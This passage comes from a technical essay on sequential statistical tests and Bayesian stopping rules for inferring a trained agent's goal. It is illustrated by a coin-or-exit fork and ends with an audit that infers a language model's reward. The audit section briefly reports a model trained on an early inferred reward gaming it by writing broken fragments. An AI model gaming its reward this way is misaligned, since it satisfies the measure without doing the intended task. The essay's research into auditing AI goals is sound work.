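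An observer who guessed correctly from the start would need about 5 trials to identify a coin-seeker, instead of 10. In practice, the observer will choose some early placements based on the wrong leading goal, which adds to the total. For a left-taker, Chernoff's rule is no better than random placement and takes about 14 trials. The observer can improve on it by keeping the coin on the left until "left" is far enough ahead of "exit", and then moving it to the right until "left" is far enough ahead of "coin". Each stage takes about 5 trials, so the total is about 10. Chernoff's rule is optimal in the limit of small error rates, but at 5% it helps to consider which rival goals have already been ruled out.

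Naghshvar and Javidi (2013) point out in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that Chernoff's proof assumed every kind of trial could separate every pair of hypotheses. The fork breaks this assumption, because a trial with the coin on the left cannot separate "coin" from "left". Nitinawarat and Veeravalli avoid the problem by choosing a trial completely at random at intervals that grow longer as the test proceeds. These trials ensure that the true goal takes the lead soon enough, but they are too rare to lengthen the test much. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli also allow trials to have different costs. The observer then seeks the most information per unit of cost, and the stopping rule stays the same.

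Choosing trials in response to the results leaves the error bounds intact, as it did for e-values, because the choice of trial has the same probability under every goal. If $u_t$ is the kind of trial and $a_t$ the agent's action, the probability of a record under goal $i$ is

$$\prod_t q_t(u_t \mid \text{history})\; P_i(a_t \mid u_t, \text{history})$$

The observer's rule $q_t$ depends on the history but not on the agent's goal, so it cancels in every likelihood ratio and the change of measure works as before. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli prove the same limit of $(M-1)/A$ for their adaptive test. However, the observer must fix the coin's position before the agent starts to move. Otherwise, the observer could see which way the agent was heading, put the coin in the other arm, and make any coin-seeker look like an exit-seeker.

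Chernoff's rule has another weakness when there are many goals. Its optimality theorem keeps the number of hypotheses fixed while the penalty for a wrong verdict grows, so nearly all the trials go into confirming a leading hypothesis that is already correct. With a thousand goals and a 5% error rate, the leading goal after two or three trials is probably wrong, and a large share of the trials goes into finding the correct one.

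Naghshvar and Javidi propose two multi-phase policies. The first starts with trials that can separate every pair of hypotheses and switches to Chernoff's rule once one hypothesis is sufficiently probable. It matches Chernoff's asymptotic result without needing his assumption about the trials. The second is designed for large numbers of hypotheses. Under a technical condition, its expected loss grows at the best possible order in both the number of hypotheses and the penalty for a wrong decision. They also apply it to a search for a target among many locations, where each look gives a yes-or-no answer that may be wrong. If the error rate of a look does not depend on the size of the area it covers, the policy is asymptotically the best possible in both respects. For more general problems, a gap remains between their policies' performance and the limits they can prove.

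## Testing a goal when the agent's competence is unknown

The tests so far have taken the competence parameter β as known. Without a value for β, the hypothesis that the agent wants the coin does not assign probabilities to actions. At the fork, a coin-seeker of competence β takes the exit arm with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta})$, which is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.2 at β = ln 4 and about 0.02 at β = 4. So "coin" is a composite hypothesis, meaning one that allows many probability distributions. It allows any exit probability from 0 to 0.5, and "exit" allows any from 0.5 to 1. Statisticians call β a nuisance parameter because it affects the data but is not what is being tested.

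An observer who guesses β may reject "coin" because the guess was wrong. The even mixture rejected "coin" for this reason after 29 coin choices in a row. A valid test of the goal must limit false rejections for every coin-seeker, however clumsy or skilful.

### Averaging over competence on both sides

Wald's own suggestion was to average. The observer chooses weights $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ for the possible values of β under each goal, and computes

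$$\Lambda^{\pi} = \frac{\int P(\text{record}\mid \text{exit},\beta)\,\pi_1(\beta)\,d\beta}{\int P(\text{record}\mid \text{coin},\beta)\,\pi_0(\beta)\,d\beta}$$

Bayesians call this ratio a Bayes factor. The change-of-measure argument still applies, but it now bounds only the false-rejection rate averaged over $\pi_0$. Tartakovsky notes that nobody knows in general how to bound the worst-case rate.

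At the fork, the worst-case rate of false rejections is far above 5%. Suppose the observer spreads the weight evenly over exit probabilities from 0 to 0.5 for "coin", and from 0.5 to 1 for "exit". Four exits in a row at the start then give a ratio of 31, which is enough to reject "coin" at a threshold of 20. An agent with β = 0 produces such a run one time in sixteen. Its ratio crosses the threshold within ten trials 11% of the time and within twenty trials 16% of the time, and by the law of the iterated logarithm it is certain to cross eventually. The test wrongly rejects "coin" almost as often for a coin-seeker with β just above 0. The average rate stays below 5% only because the test hardly ever rejects "coin" for skilful coin-seekers.

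That may be acceptable to someone who screens thousands of agents and knows how competence varies among them, but it is little use for testing a single agent of unknown competence.

One exception is a version of the t-test, described by Ramdas and colleagues, in which both hypotheses share an unknown variance. Averaging over that variance under both hypotheses, with one particular set of weights, gives a valid e-process. The proof relies on the fact that multiplying all the measurements by a constant changes the variance but not the hypothesis, and competence at the fork has no such symmetry.

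### Universal inference

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, replace the average in the denominator with a maximum. In the sequential form of their test, the observer predicts each action from the earlier ones, multiplies together the probabilities those predictions gave to the actions that occurred, and divides by the probability of the whole record under the best-fitting coin-seeker:

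$$E_t = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{t}\hat q_{i-1}(a_i)}{\max_{\beta\ge 0}\ \prod_{i=1}^{t}P(a_i\mid \text{coin},\beta)}$$

Here $\hat q_{i-1}$ is any prediction made from the first $i-1$ actions. If the denominator used the agent's true β, the ratio would be a bettor's wealth, and Ville's inequality would apply. The best-fitting β makes the denominator at least as large as the true β does, so $E_t$ never exceeds that wealth. It therefore reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, whatever the true β.

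The numerator must not depend on the action it predicts. If an observer maximises both the numerator and the denominator, the ratio is 2 after one exit choice and 1 after one coin choice, so it averages 1.5 for an agent with β = 0.

The method needs almost no assumptions, but it loses power as a result. In the original version, the observer estimates the alternative from half of the data and tests on the other half. For normally distributed data with many unknown means, Wasserman and colleagues calculate that the squared radius of the resulting confidence set is about four times that of the standard one. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives the typical loss as a factor of 2 to 4 in well-behaved problems without nuisance parameters. Wasserman and colleagues also simulated a test of whether 200 observations came from one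 normal distribution or a mixture of two. With a permitted error of 10%, the false-rejection rate was close to zero. A test based on resampling had more power but no guaranteed error rate. The sequential form wastes less data because it uses each action first to test a prediction and then to improve the next one.

The observer must also refit the denominator after every action. This can take a lot of computation, but under the Boltzmann rule with fixed action values, the log-likelihood has a single peak in β, so a simple search finds the maximum. Where the maximum is hard to find, the observer can use any upper bound on it instead, though the test then loses some more power.

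The same kind of numerator can replace the average in Tartakovsky's test for several composite goals, which already divides by each goal's best fit.

### The reverse information projection

Averaging in the denominator can also give a valid test, if the observer picks the right weights. Let $q$ be the alternative's probabilities, and consider every mixture $P_W$ of the distributions that the null allows. The reverse information projection of $q$ is the mixture closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the e-value is the likelihood ratio against that mixture:

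$$p^* = \arg\min_{P_W} D(q\,\|\,P_W), \qquad E = \frac{q}{p^*}$$

This ratio has an expected value of at most 1 under every distribution in the null, and not just on average. To see why, take any distribution $p$ in the null and mix a small share ε of it into $p^*$. Since $p^*$ is already the closest mixture, the divergence cannot fall. Its rate of change at ε = 0 is $1 - \sum_x q(x)\,p(x)/p^*(x)$, so this must be at least zero. Therefore

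$$E_p\!\left[\frac{q}{p^*}\right] = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p^*(x)} \le 1$$

Grünwald and colleagues proved that, given some conditions including a finite divergence, this e-value also has the highest expected log-wealth under $q$ of any e-value for the null. *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2024) removes all of these conditions. It shows that for any null and any single alternative there is an e-value $X^*$, called the numeraire, such that $X/X^*$ has an expected value of at most 1 under the alternative for every e-value $X$. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) explains that the projection can then replace the whole null, as if the null were a single distribution.

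Ramdas and colleagues describe finding the best bet as easy in some problems and hard in others. In well-behaved cases, according to *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, multiplying the best bets on single trials gives the best bet on the whole run, so the observer need only solve the problem for one trial. But a sequence of these e-values isn't always an e-process, particularly if the alternative is learned during the run. When the sequence is an e-process, it is always at least as large as the universal version with the same numerator.

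### The best bet at the fork

Let the null be "takes the coin arm with probability at least 0.5", and let the alternative be an exit-seeker with β = ln 4. Of all the exit probabilities the null allows, the closest to 0.8 is 0.5. The projection therefore puts all its weight on β = 0, and the best bet pays 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for an exit choice and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a coin choice. If the agent really takes the exit with probability θ, the expected payout per £1 is

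$$1.6\,\theta + 0.4\,(1-\theta) = 0.4 + 1.2\,\theta$$

which is at most £1 whenever θ is at most 0.5.

With an exit-seeker, log-wealth grows on average by

$$0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$$

nats per trial (a nat is the unit of evidence when logarithms are natural). With known competence it grew by 0.83, so the same amount of evidence now takes about 4.3 times as many trials. Rejecting "coin" at £20 takes seven exits in a row instead of three, and about 17 trials on average instead of 5. The ratio of 17 to 5 is less than 4.3 because the test with known competence overshoots £20 by more.

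Most of this slowdown comes from guarding against false rejection of coin-seekers that can barely tell the arms apart. The chance of ever falsely rejecting "coin" is about 3.7% for an agent with β = 0 and about 1 in 61,000 for a coin-seeker with β = ln 4. An observer who can rule out very clumsy agents recovers much of the lost speed. If a coin-seeker is known to take the coin at least 70% of the time, the best bet multiplies wealth by 0.8/0.3 when the agent passes up the coin and by 0.2/0.7 when it takes it, and log-wealth grows by 0.53 per trial on average.

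If the exit-seeker's competence is also unknown, an observer can divide the £1 evenly among bettors who back exit probabilities from 0.5 to 1, all betting against β = 0. This test also rejects "coin" after seven exits in a row.

Universal inference leads to the same conclusions here. Once exits outnumber coins, the best-fitting coin-seeker is the one with β = 0, so both methods divide by the same number. The two methods differ when the rival goal is "take the left arm". Because the observer places the coin at random, a coin-seeker of any competence goes left exactly half the time. An observer who records only "left" or "right" therefore has a simple null, and can bet 1.6 on left and 0.4 on right. Ramdas and colleagues describe how discarding part of the data in this way can also remove the nuisance parameter. Discarding it loses nothing in this case, because the projection leads to the same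 bet.

Suppose the agent goes left in 13 of 16 trials and takes the exit in 6 of the 16. The bet on sides is worth £28.82, enough to reject "coin". Universal inference uses the same numerator but fits an exit rate of 6/16 to the null, which gives £17.39, too little to reject the null.

### Competence that changes from trial to trial

The 1.6-to-0.4 bet remains valid even if the agent tires, learns or finds some trials harder than others. If $\theta_t$ is the chance that the agent takes the exit on trial $t$, given everything that has happened before, then the expected payout on that trial is $0.4 + 1.2\,\theta_t$ per £1. This is at most £1 as long as $\theta_t$ is at most 0.5. The bettor's wealth then cannot rise on average on any trial, and Ville's inequality limits false rejections to 5% even if β changes on every trial.

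This covers a coin-seeker that becomes partly sated after taking a coin, since it still prefers the coin arm, but not one that repeats its first choice forever. If that first choice is the exit, the test still rejects "coin".

Universal inference needs more care, because its denominator uses a single value of β for the whole record. A coin-seeker might never err on odd-numbered trials and choose at random on even-numbered ones. An observer whose numerator matches this pattern will typically see the ratio grow by a factor of about 1.5 with each pair of trials, and will reject "coin" after about 14 trials. The test has correctly rejected a coin-seeker of constant competence, but the observer wanted to know whether the agent was seeking the coin at all. The problem goes away if the numerator never gives the exit a probability below 0.5, because the ratio is then no larger than the wealth from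 a series of bets against β = 0.

### Agents that barely pursue anything

As β approaches 0, every goal predicts random choice. The table shows the effect at the fork when the agent seeks the exit. The trial figures are the logarithm of 20 divided by the growth rate, so they leave out overshoot.

| Exit-seeker takes the exit | β | Growth per trial, β known | Growth per trial, β unknown | Trials to £20, known | Trials to £20, unknown |
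|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.081 | 0.020 | 37 | 149 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 3.6 | 15.5 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.65 | 0.49 | 1.1 | 6.1 |

For small β, the growth rate with unknown competence is about β²/8, so halving the agent's competence roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Even a perfect exit-seeker at most doubles the bettor's money on each trial, because the null includes an agent that takes the exit half the time.

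This also complicates the choice of a best bet. One criterion from Grünwald and colleagues picks the bet with the highest growth rate under the least favourable alternative. If "exit" includes exit-seekers with β as low as 0, the least favourable one is indistinguishable from a coin-seeker, and no bet has a positive growth rate. *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (2026) shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes, never betting then satisfies the criterion. A second criterion, which compares each bet with the best one for the agent's true behaviour, still gives a useful answer. The observer can also leave a gap between the hypotheses, which *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) shows is enough to make the first criterion useful again. At the fork, this could mean testing only for exit-seekers that take the exit at least 60% of the time.

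### When the agent may be bad at getting what it wants

All of this assumes that β is not negative. A coin-seeker with β = −ln 4 takes the exit with probability 0.8, the same as an exit-seeker with β = ln 4. If the null hypothesis includes negative β, then "coin" is consistent with every exit probability between 0 and 1, so any bet on a trial could be at unfair odds.

Negative competence is a special case of a serious problem: behaviour alone rules out no goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function $R$, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy $p(R)$. The paper's first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from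 that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Levels like those with the moved coin in CoinRun do not help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows what the agent does in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together.

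1. Any pair that fits the behaviour determines the policy, because one can run the planner on the reward function. A description of the policy is therefore hardly longer than a description of the simplest pair that fits.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair has a planner that ignores rewards and an agent that wants nothing. Another has a planner that greedily takes the most rewarding action, and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does anyway.
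3. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. For any pair $(p, R)$, the pair $(-p, -R)$ predicts the same behaviour and is almost equally simple. It describes an agent that wants the opposite and is just as bad at getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann, who wrote about humans, also conjecture that any sensible account of a human's goals and biases is far more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this with how much detail it takes to describe human biases, how judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and the long failure to find a simple theory. The conjecture is less persuasive for a small trained agent, where "wants the coin, with β = ln 4" is already a very short description. But the fourth step does not need the conjecture, and it applies to the small agent too. The argument does depend on the programming language used to measure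 length. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it fails for contrived languages, and that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable one.

One reply is that the same argument would apply to physics. A physicist explains the world by laws and initial conditions, but one could also split the same history into trivial laws and a very detailed starting state. If a preference for simplicity cannot settle that case either, the problem may be that dividing an explanation into two parts requires more than prediction does. This is a fair point about Occam's razor, but an observer who wants to know the agent's goal still needs the division.

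In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He considers it doable because people already share most of the assumptions they use to interpret one another. He and Mindermann call these beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational "normative assumptions", and observation alone cannot supply them. In a test, they enter through the behaviour model. One such assumption, that β is at least 0, is enough to make "coin" testable at the fork.

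A weaker assumption can also work. The observer can allow negative β but assume that the agent seeks either the coin or the exit and that its β is the same in every kind of trial. The observer can then run some trials with the coin and the exit together in one arm and nothing in the other. The full arm is better under both goals, so these trials measure β, including its sign, before the observer knows the agent's goal. An exit-seeker with β = ln 4 takes the full arm 80% of the time, and a coin-seeker with β = −ln 4 takes it 20% of the time. The theorem still applies if the observer doesn't assume that β is the same in every kind of trial, since a planner could be competent in these trials and perverse at the fork.

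For more complicated agents, an observer could try to learn the planner from tasks where the goal is known, then use it where the goal is unknown. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Rohin Shah and others tried learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps in 2019 and ran into significant practical challenges.

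Inspecting the agent's internal workings can also provide evidence about its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and judge her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge her chances by his manner. These opposite goals lead to the same call. An observer could distinguish them by inspecting her algorithm if it computed the chance of winning from the cards in one case and from Bob's behaviour in the other. But this works only if the observer can tell what each part of the algorithm represents, which is harder in a brain or a neural network than in a program with labelled variables.

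### Asking whether there is a goal at all

One of the degenerate explanations was an agent that has no goal and follows a fixed habit. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat this explanation as a serious rival and calculate the probability that a system pursues a goal rather than just reacting to its inputs.

Their agents make mistakes at an unknown rate. At each step, an agent takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Instead of guessing ε, they average over all values from 0 to 1. If there are $A$ possible actions, exactly one of them is best at each step, and the system takes it $m$ times and misses it $k$ times, the probability of the record is

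$$\frac{m!\,k!}{(m+k+1)!}\left(\frac{1}{A-1}\right)^{k}$$

They then average over the possible goals. A "device" in their experiments reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, and they average over its action probabilities in the same way. They give agents and devices equal prior probability.

The experiments used a triangle on a grid with four coloured balloons. The experimenters chose its path by hand, so the results are illustrations, not measurements of a trained agent. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test classified it as a "device" with near certainty. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under "agent" as under "device". An inefficient route to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, still favoured "agent" by a factor of nearly 100,000, because a purely reactive system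 would have had trouble reaching the balloon. When the triangle followed the walls, the test classified it as a "device".

In another path, the triangle appeared to change which balloon it was heading for. A model of an agent with one fixed goal explained this path much worse than the device model did, but a model of an agent that could switch goals explained it much better than either. Whether a test finds a goal can therefore depend on whether the behaviour model allows goals to change. For 100 random moves, the probability of "device" was 0.92, although a model that chose moves at random would have made those moves about 20 times as probable as the device model did.

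Averaging over every error rate makes "coin" and "exit" impossible to separate at the fork, however many trials are run. With only two actions, the formula becomes $m!\,k!/(m+k+1)!$, which is unchanged when $m$ and $k$ swap places, so both goals give every possible record the same probability. This is the sign flip again, because an error rate above one half describes an agent that is worse than random at getting what it wants. Limiting ε to at most one half fixes the problem. With four actions the formula is no longer symmetric, because errors are spread over three wrong actions while success always means the same one.

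Orseau and colleagues present their result as a subjective probability and do not claim to control false rejections. Because they average over both agents and devices, their method shares the weakness of Wald's mixture and may often mistake a particular device for an agent. An observer could control false rejections for every device by putting the best-fitting device in the denominator of the likelihood ratio, as in universal inference, but that test would take much longer to find a goal. If a path never requires two different actions in the same local situation, some device predicts it with certainty, and the test can never reject "device" on that path, even if the path leads directly to a balloon.

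## Bayesian stopping rules and their guarantees

Orseau and colleagues report the probability that a system has a goal. Many observers would rather have this probability than an error rate, since they want to know how likely it is that the agent wants the coin. They can also use the probability to decide when to stop observing.

### Stopping at a posterior limit

Suppose the agent's competence at the fork is known again (β = ln 4). Let $p$ be the prior probability that it seeks the coin, and let $\Lambda_n$ be the likelihood ratio of "exit" to "coin" after $n$ trials. The posterior probability of "coin" is then $p/(p+(1-p)\Lambda_n)$. An observer who rejects "coin" once this probability falls to a limit η is waiting for

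$$\Lambda_n \ge \frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With even prior odds and a limit of 5%, the threshold on the right-hand side is 19, which is also Wald's upper threshold for 5% errors. The exit arm must therefore lead by three. If the observer starts with a probability of 0.1 for "coin", the threshold drops to 2.1. A lead of one then lowers the posterior probability of "coin" to 0.027, and the observer stops.

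In 1963 D. Kerridge proved a limit on how often such a rule misleads. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge’s law*, extends the proof to unequal priors. The proof is the same change of measure that bounds the errors of Wald's test, and it gives

$$P_{\text{coin}}(\text{posterior ever reaches } \eta) \le \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For two fully specified goals, this is Ville's inequality with the threshold in place of 1/α. A posterior limit is therefore an anytime-valid test of "coin", but its α depends partly on the prior. With even prior odds, the bound on the false rejection rate is 1/19, or 5.3%, and the exact rate is 1/64. With a prior of 0.1 on "coin", the bound is 47% and the exact rate is 25%, which is the chance that a coin-seeker's exits ever outnumber its coins.

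The bound weakens as the list of goals grows. Fowlie treats all the false goals as a single mixture, weighted by their priors. With $k$ equally likely goals, the second factor is $k-1$. At a 5% limit with 20 goals, the bound is exactly 1, so it guarantees nothing. Each goal starts with a probability of 5%, so the observer would reject all of them before the first trial.

### What each school guarantees

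The table shows what a 5% posterior limit does at the fork if the observer keeps testing until "coin" is rejected, however long that takes. The last column assumes that the prior matches the true share of coin-seekers among the agents tested.

| Prior probability of "coin" | Exit lead required | Coin-seekers rejected | Coin-seekers among rejected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 25% | 2.7% |
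| 0.5 | 3 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.4% | 3.4% |

In the first row, a batch of 1,000 agents contains 100 coin-seekers and 900 exit-seekers. The rule eventually rejects all the exit-seekers and 25 of the coin-seekers, so 25 of the 925 rejections are wrong. This is a bad test by the frequentist standard, which is the error rate for each kind of agent, because it rejects a quarter of the coin-seekers. But a Bayesian could correctly reply that 97% of its rejections are right.

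Either guarantee can hold while the other fails. Suppose the observer assigns a prior of 0.1 to coin-seeking, but half the agents seek the coin. The false-rejection rate is still 25%, but now 20% of the rejected agents are coin-seekers. Or suppose a frequentist requires a lead of three, and 99% of the agents seek the coin. The test rejects only 1.6% of coin-seekers, yet they make up 61% of the agents it rejects. A Bayesian with the right prior would have waited for a lead of six. This difference matters when discarding agents in a screen for a rare bad goal.

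Nobody knows what share of trained agents seek the exit. In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good suggested working backwards from an imaginary result. An observer can imagine how far the exit arm would have to lead before the two goals seemed equally likely. If it would have to lead by three, the prior odds on "coin" must be 64 to 1. This method makes the observer's opinion explicit, but it doesn't make that opinion match the population.

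### Stopping when another trial is not worth its cost

A 5% limit takes no account of what trials and mistakes cost. Wald, and then Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick in 1949, studied a rule that does. Let $q$ be the current posterior probability of "coin", $c$ the cost of a trial, $L_F$ the loss from a false rejection and $L_M$ the loss from a missed one. In the form that Wang gives for any number of hypotheses, applied here to two, the lowest expected cost from this point on is

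$$V(q) = \min\big\{\, q L_F,\;\; (1-q) L_M,\;\; c + E[V(q')] \,\big\}$$

where $q'$ is the posterior after one more trial. The three terms are the expected costs of rejecting "coin" now, accepting it now, and running another trial before choosing again in the best possible way. The observer takes whichever is smallest.

A trial can be worth running because of the trials that may follow it, so a rule that considers only the next trial can stop far too early. Suppose either mistake is as bad as running 100 trials, the prior odds are even, and the first choice was an exit. Rejecting "coin" now has an expected loss of 20 trials. After exactly one more trial, the exit arm will either lead by two or be level, and the expected loss averaged over these cases is still 20, so an observer who looks only one trial ahead would stop. But an observer who continues until one arm leads by three has an expected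 loss of only 5.4 from this point, including the trials run.

With even prior odds, the best plan at the fork is to stop at a lead of one if a mistake is as bad as 10 extra trials, three if it is as bad as 100, and five if it is as bad as 1,000. The optimality proof for Wald's test implies that each of these rules is an SPRT, because continuing is worthwhile only while the posterior lies within a single fixed range. That range depends only on how bad a mistake is relative to a trial, but the prior determines how much evidence it takes to leave it, so two observers who weigh mistakes and trials the same way may need different leads if their priors differ.

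In this approach, the error rates follow from the losses assigned to mistakes and trials, so no one chooses α or δ. At the fork, the error rates are 20% in each direction if a mistake is as bad as 10 trials and 1.5% if it is as bad as 100. This is sensible if the observer can assign a loss to a mistake, but that is much harder to do for deploying an agent with the wrong goal than for running a trial.

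### Does the stopping rule matter?

Neither the posterior nor the expected loss depends on why the observer stopped. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) gives a short proof. Given the record, a stopping rule that uses only the record has the same probability of stopping under both hypotheses, so this probability cancels in the likelihood ratio.

Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage concluded from this in 1963 that researchers may collect data until they have proved their point or run out of "time, money, or patience". *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), which takes the opposing side, recounts that they granted that repeated looks at the data will eventually make an ordinary significance test reject a true null hypothesis, but held that the data mean the same as if the researcher had planned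 that sample size. Error statisticians reply that the chance of being misled is part of what a result means, and the dispute continues.

The 1962 discussion contains most of the positions on stopping rules. Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios ignore the stopping rule, but he thought this counted against Bayesian methods. He said that if a man stops only once his data are far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He also asked whether a determined experimenter could push a Bayesian's posterior as far as he liked.

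Savage said no, and gave an example that works like the fork. An urn holds either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. An experimenter wants to show that it is mostly red, so he draws balls, replacing each one, until the likelihood ratio exceeds 10. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3, so he needs to draw three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, his chance of ever succeeding is at most 1/10 by the general bound, and exactly 1/27.

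George Barnard, from whom Savage had learned the principle in 1952, now thought it held only for a choice among specified alternatives. If someone asks whether the data fit a single hypothesis, with no rival, there is no likelihood ratio, and Barnard thought the stopping rule mattered. This distinction seems right. It means the principle applies to the fork but not to Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test, which names no alternative.

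The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder revived the Bayesian case in 2014 with simulations. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeats and extends them. Rouder generated 20,000 data sets from a null hypothesis with mean zero and 20,000 from an alternative whose mean was drawn from a normal distribution. Sampling stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. Among runs that ended with, for example, odds of 3 to 1 for the alternative, about three times as many had come from the alternative as from the null. This property is called calibration, and it is a theorem. The fork example is an instance of it, since the posterior at stopping was 0.027 and 2.7% of the rejected agents were coin-seekers.

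### Priors over competence

In his reply to Armitage, Savage conceded that if a quantity is only slightly negative, a determined experimenter is almost sure to convince a Bayesian with a broad prior that it is positive. He accepted this because such a Bayesian was confident from the start that the quantity was not close to zero. On average over the prior, the experimenter still rarely succeeds.

A coin-seeker whose competence is close to zero is in this position. Suppose the observer gives the two goals even odds and spreads belief evenly over exit probabilities within each goal, as in the example of Wald's mixture. As before, a 5% posterior limit rejects "coin" within ten trials for 11% of agents with β = 0, but it does so for 4.0% of coin-seekers that take the exit 40% of the time and 0.2% of those that take it 20% of the time. The average rejection rate over the prior is 2.0%.

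Kerridge's bound applies only to that average, a kind of guarantee that Hendriksen and colleagues call "semi-frequentist". This may satisfy an observer who believes the prior, but someone who chose a uniform prior for convenience has no particular reason to be satisfied with it.

Calibration also becomes an average over the prior on competence. After four exits in a row, this observer gives "coin" a posterior of 3.1%, which is correct for a population whose competence follows the prior. But if half the agents in a batch are coin-seekers and every agent chooses the better arm for its goal only 60% of the time, 16.5% of those that start with four exits are coin-seekers. If the agents choose the better arm 80% of the time, the figure is 0.4%.

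De Heide and Grünwald found the same weakness in a standard Bayesian t-test, which uses a very wide prior for the effect size. Their example tested whether a new fertiliser changes the height of wheat. When they drew the true effect from the prior, the odds were calibrated, even with early stopping. But when they fixed the mean height with the fertiliser at 1.3 metres, against 1 metre under the null, the odds were slightly off for samples of ten and far off when sampling stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1. On average, the test overstated the evidence whenever sampling stopped early.

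They argue that few people believe the priors they use. One popular prior for the bias of a coin makes it ten times as probable that the chance of heads is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as that the coin is nearly fair. Someone who believed this should accept a bet that pays 11 cents if the chance is that extreme and loses a dollar if the coin is nearly fair. Most of the Bayesians they asked refused the bet, though all were willing to use this prior for testing. Some default priors also change with the sample size or the stopping rule, so an observer who stops unexpectedly cannot say which prior applies. With these priors, even the claim that the posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule fails.

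A Bayesian stopping rule may still perform well by frequentist standards, but this has to be checked. De Heide and Grünwald cite a simulation study of the Bayesian t-test by Schönbrodt and colleagues. The rule took at least 20 observations and stopped when the odds reached 7 to 1 for or against the null hypothesis. When the true effect was 0.3 standard deviations or more, it failed to reject the null less than 4% of the time. It also needed considerably fewer observations on average than the standard t-test.

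An observer who needs a guarantee for every coin-seeker can also choose the prior to provide it, as the reverse information projection does. At the fork, the projection picks a prior that is certain β = 0, which hardly anyone would believe about coin-seekers. Hendriksen and colleagues think that exact error guarantees may be unnecessary in exploratory work, but that most researchers would want them when a decision involves money or health. Deciding whether to deploy an agent surely belongs in the second category.

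### Inferring a language model's reward in rounds

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential Bayesian inference to the goals of real language models. The method infers a reward function, which gives each piece of text a score, and tracks the uncertainty about that function as data arrive. It does not choose between two named goals.

The experiments used six small models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with between 70 million and about 1 billion parameters. Each model was trained into an "expert" version by reinforcement learning, with rewards for text that a separate classifier scored as non-toxic. On a set of high-risk prompts, the original models produced toxic continuations 12% to 26% of the time, and most of the experts did so 2% of the time or less. Because the experts' true training objective was known, the inferred reward could be checked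 against it.

1. For each prompt from a public collection of about 99,000, the original model and the expert each wrote a continuation of about 20 tokens.
2. The reward was a weighted sum of features taken from the language model's own internal representation of the text. The auditor started with a normal prior centred on zero for every weight.
3. The behaviour model was the Boltzmann rule for two options. It treated the expert's text as the preferred one in each pair, with a fixed competence parameter.
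4. The data came in five equal rounds, and the posterior from each round became the prior for the next. An exact posterior would have been too hard to compute, so the auditor fitted a separate normal distribution to each weight.

For the Llama model, the posterior narrowed in every round, and the reward became better at picking out the expert's text. Bou and colleagues then trained the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by writing broken fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. A conference version by Bou and colleagues (2026) reports that the method also works for a preference for helpful answers.

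These measurements come from real systems and concern an inferred objective rather than a single behaviour. But that objective is the one that best separates two models' outputs under an assumed form of reward. The study ran for a fixed five rounds, with no stopping rule, and it gives no error rate for a conclusion about the goal.

Could an auditor stop once the posterior is narrow enough? Bou and colleagues treat narrowing as evidence that fewer reward functions remain plausible, and suggest that a widening posterior would reveal conflicting data or a badly specified reward. With this model, though, the best fit can never widen. At the optimum, the variance of each weight satisfies

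$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2} + E\Big[\sum_{\text{pairs}} \alpha^2 x^2 s(1-s)\Big]$$

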